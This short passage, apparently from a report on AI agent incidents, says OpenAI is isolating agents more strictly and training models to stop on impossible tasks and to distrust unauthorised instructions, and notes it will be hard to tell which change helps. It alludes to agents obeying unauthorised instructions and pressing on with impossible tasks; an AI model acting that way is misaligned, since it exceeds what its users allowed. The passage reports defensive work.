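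OpenAI is addressing both causes by isolating agents more strictly and by training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. If such incidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.
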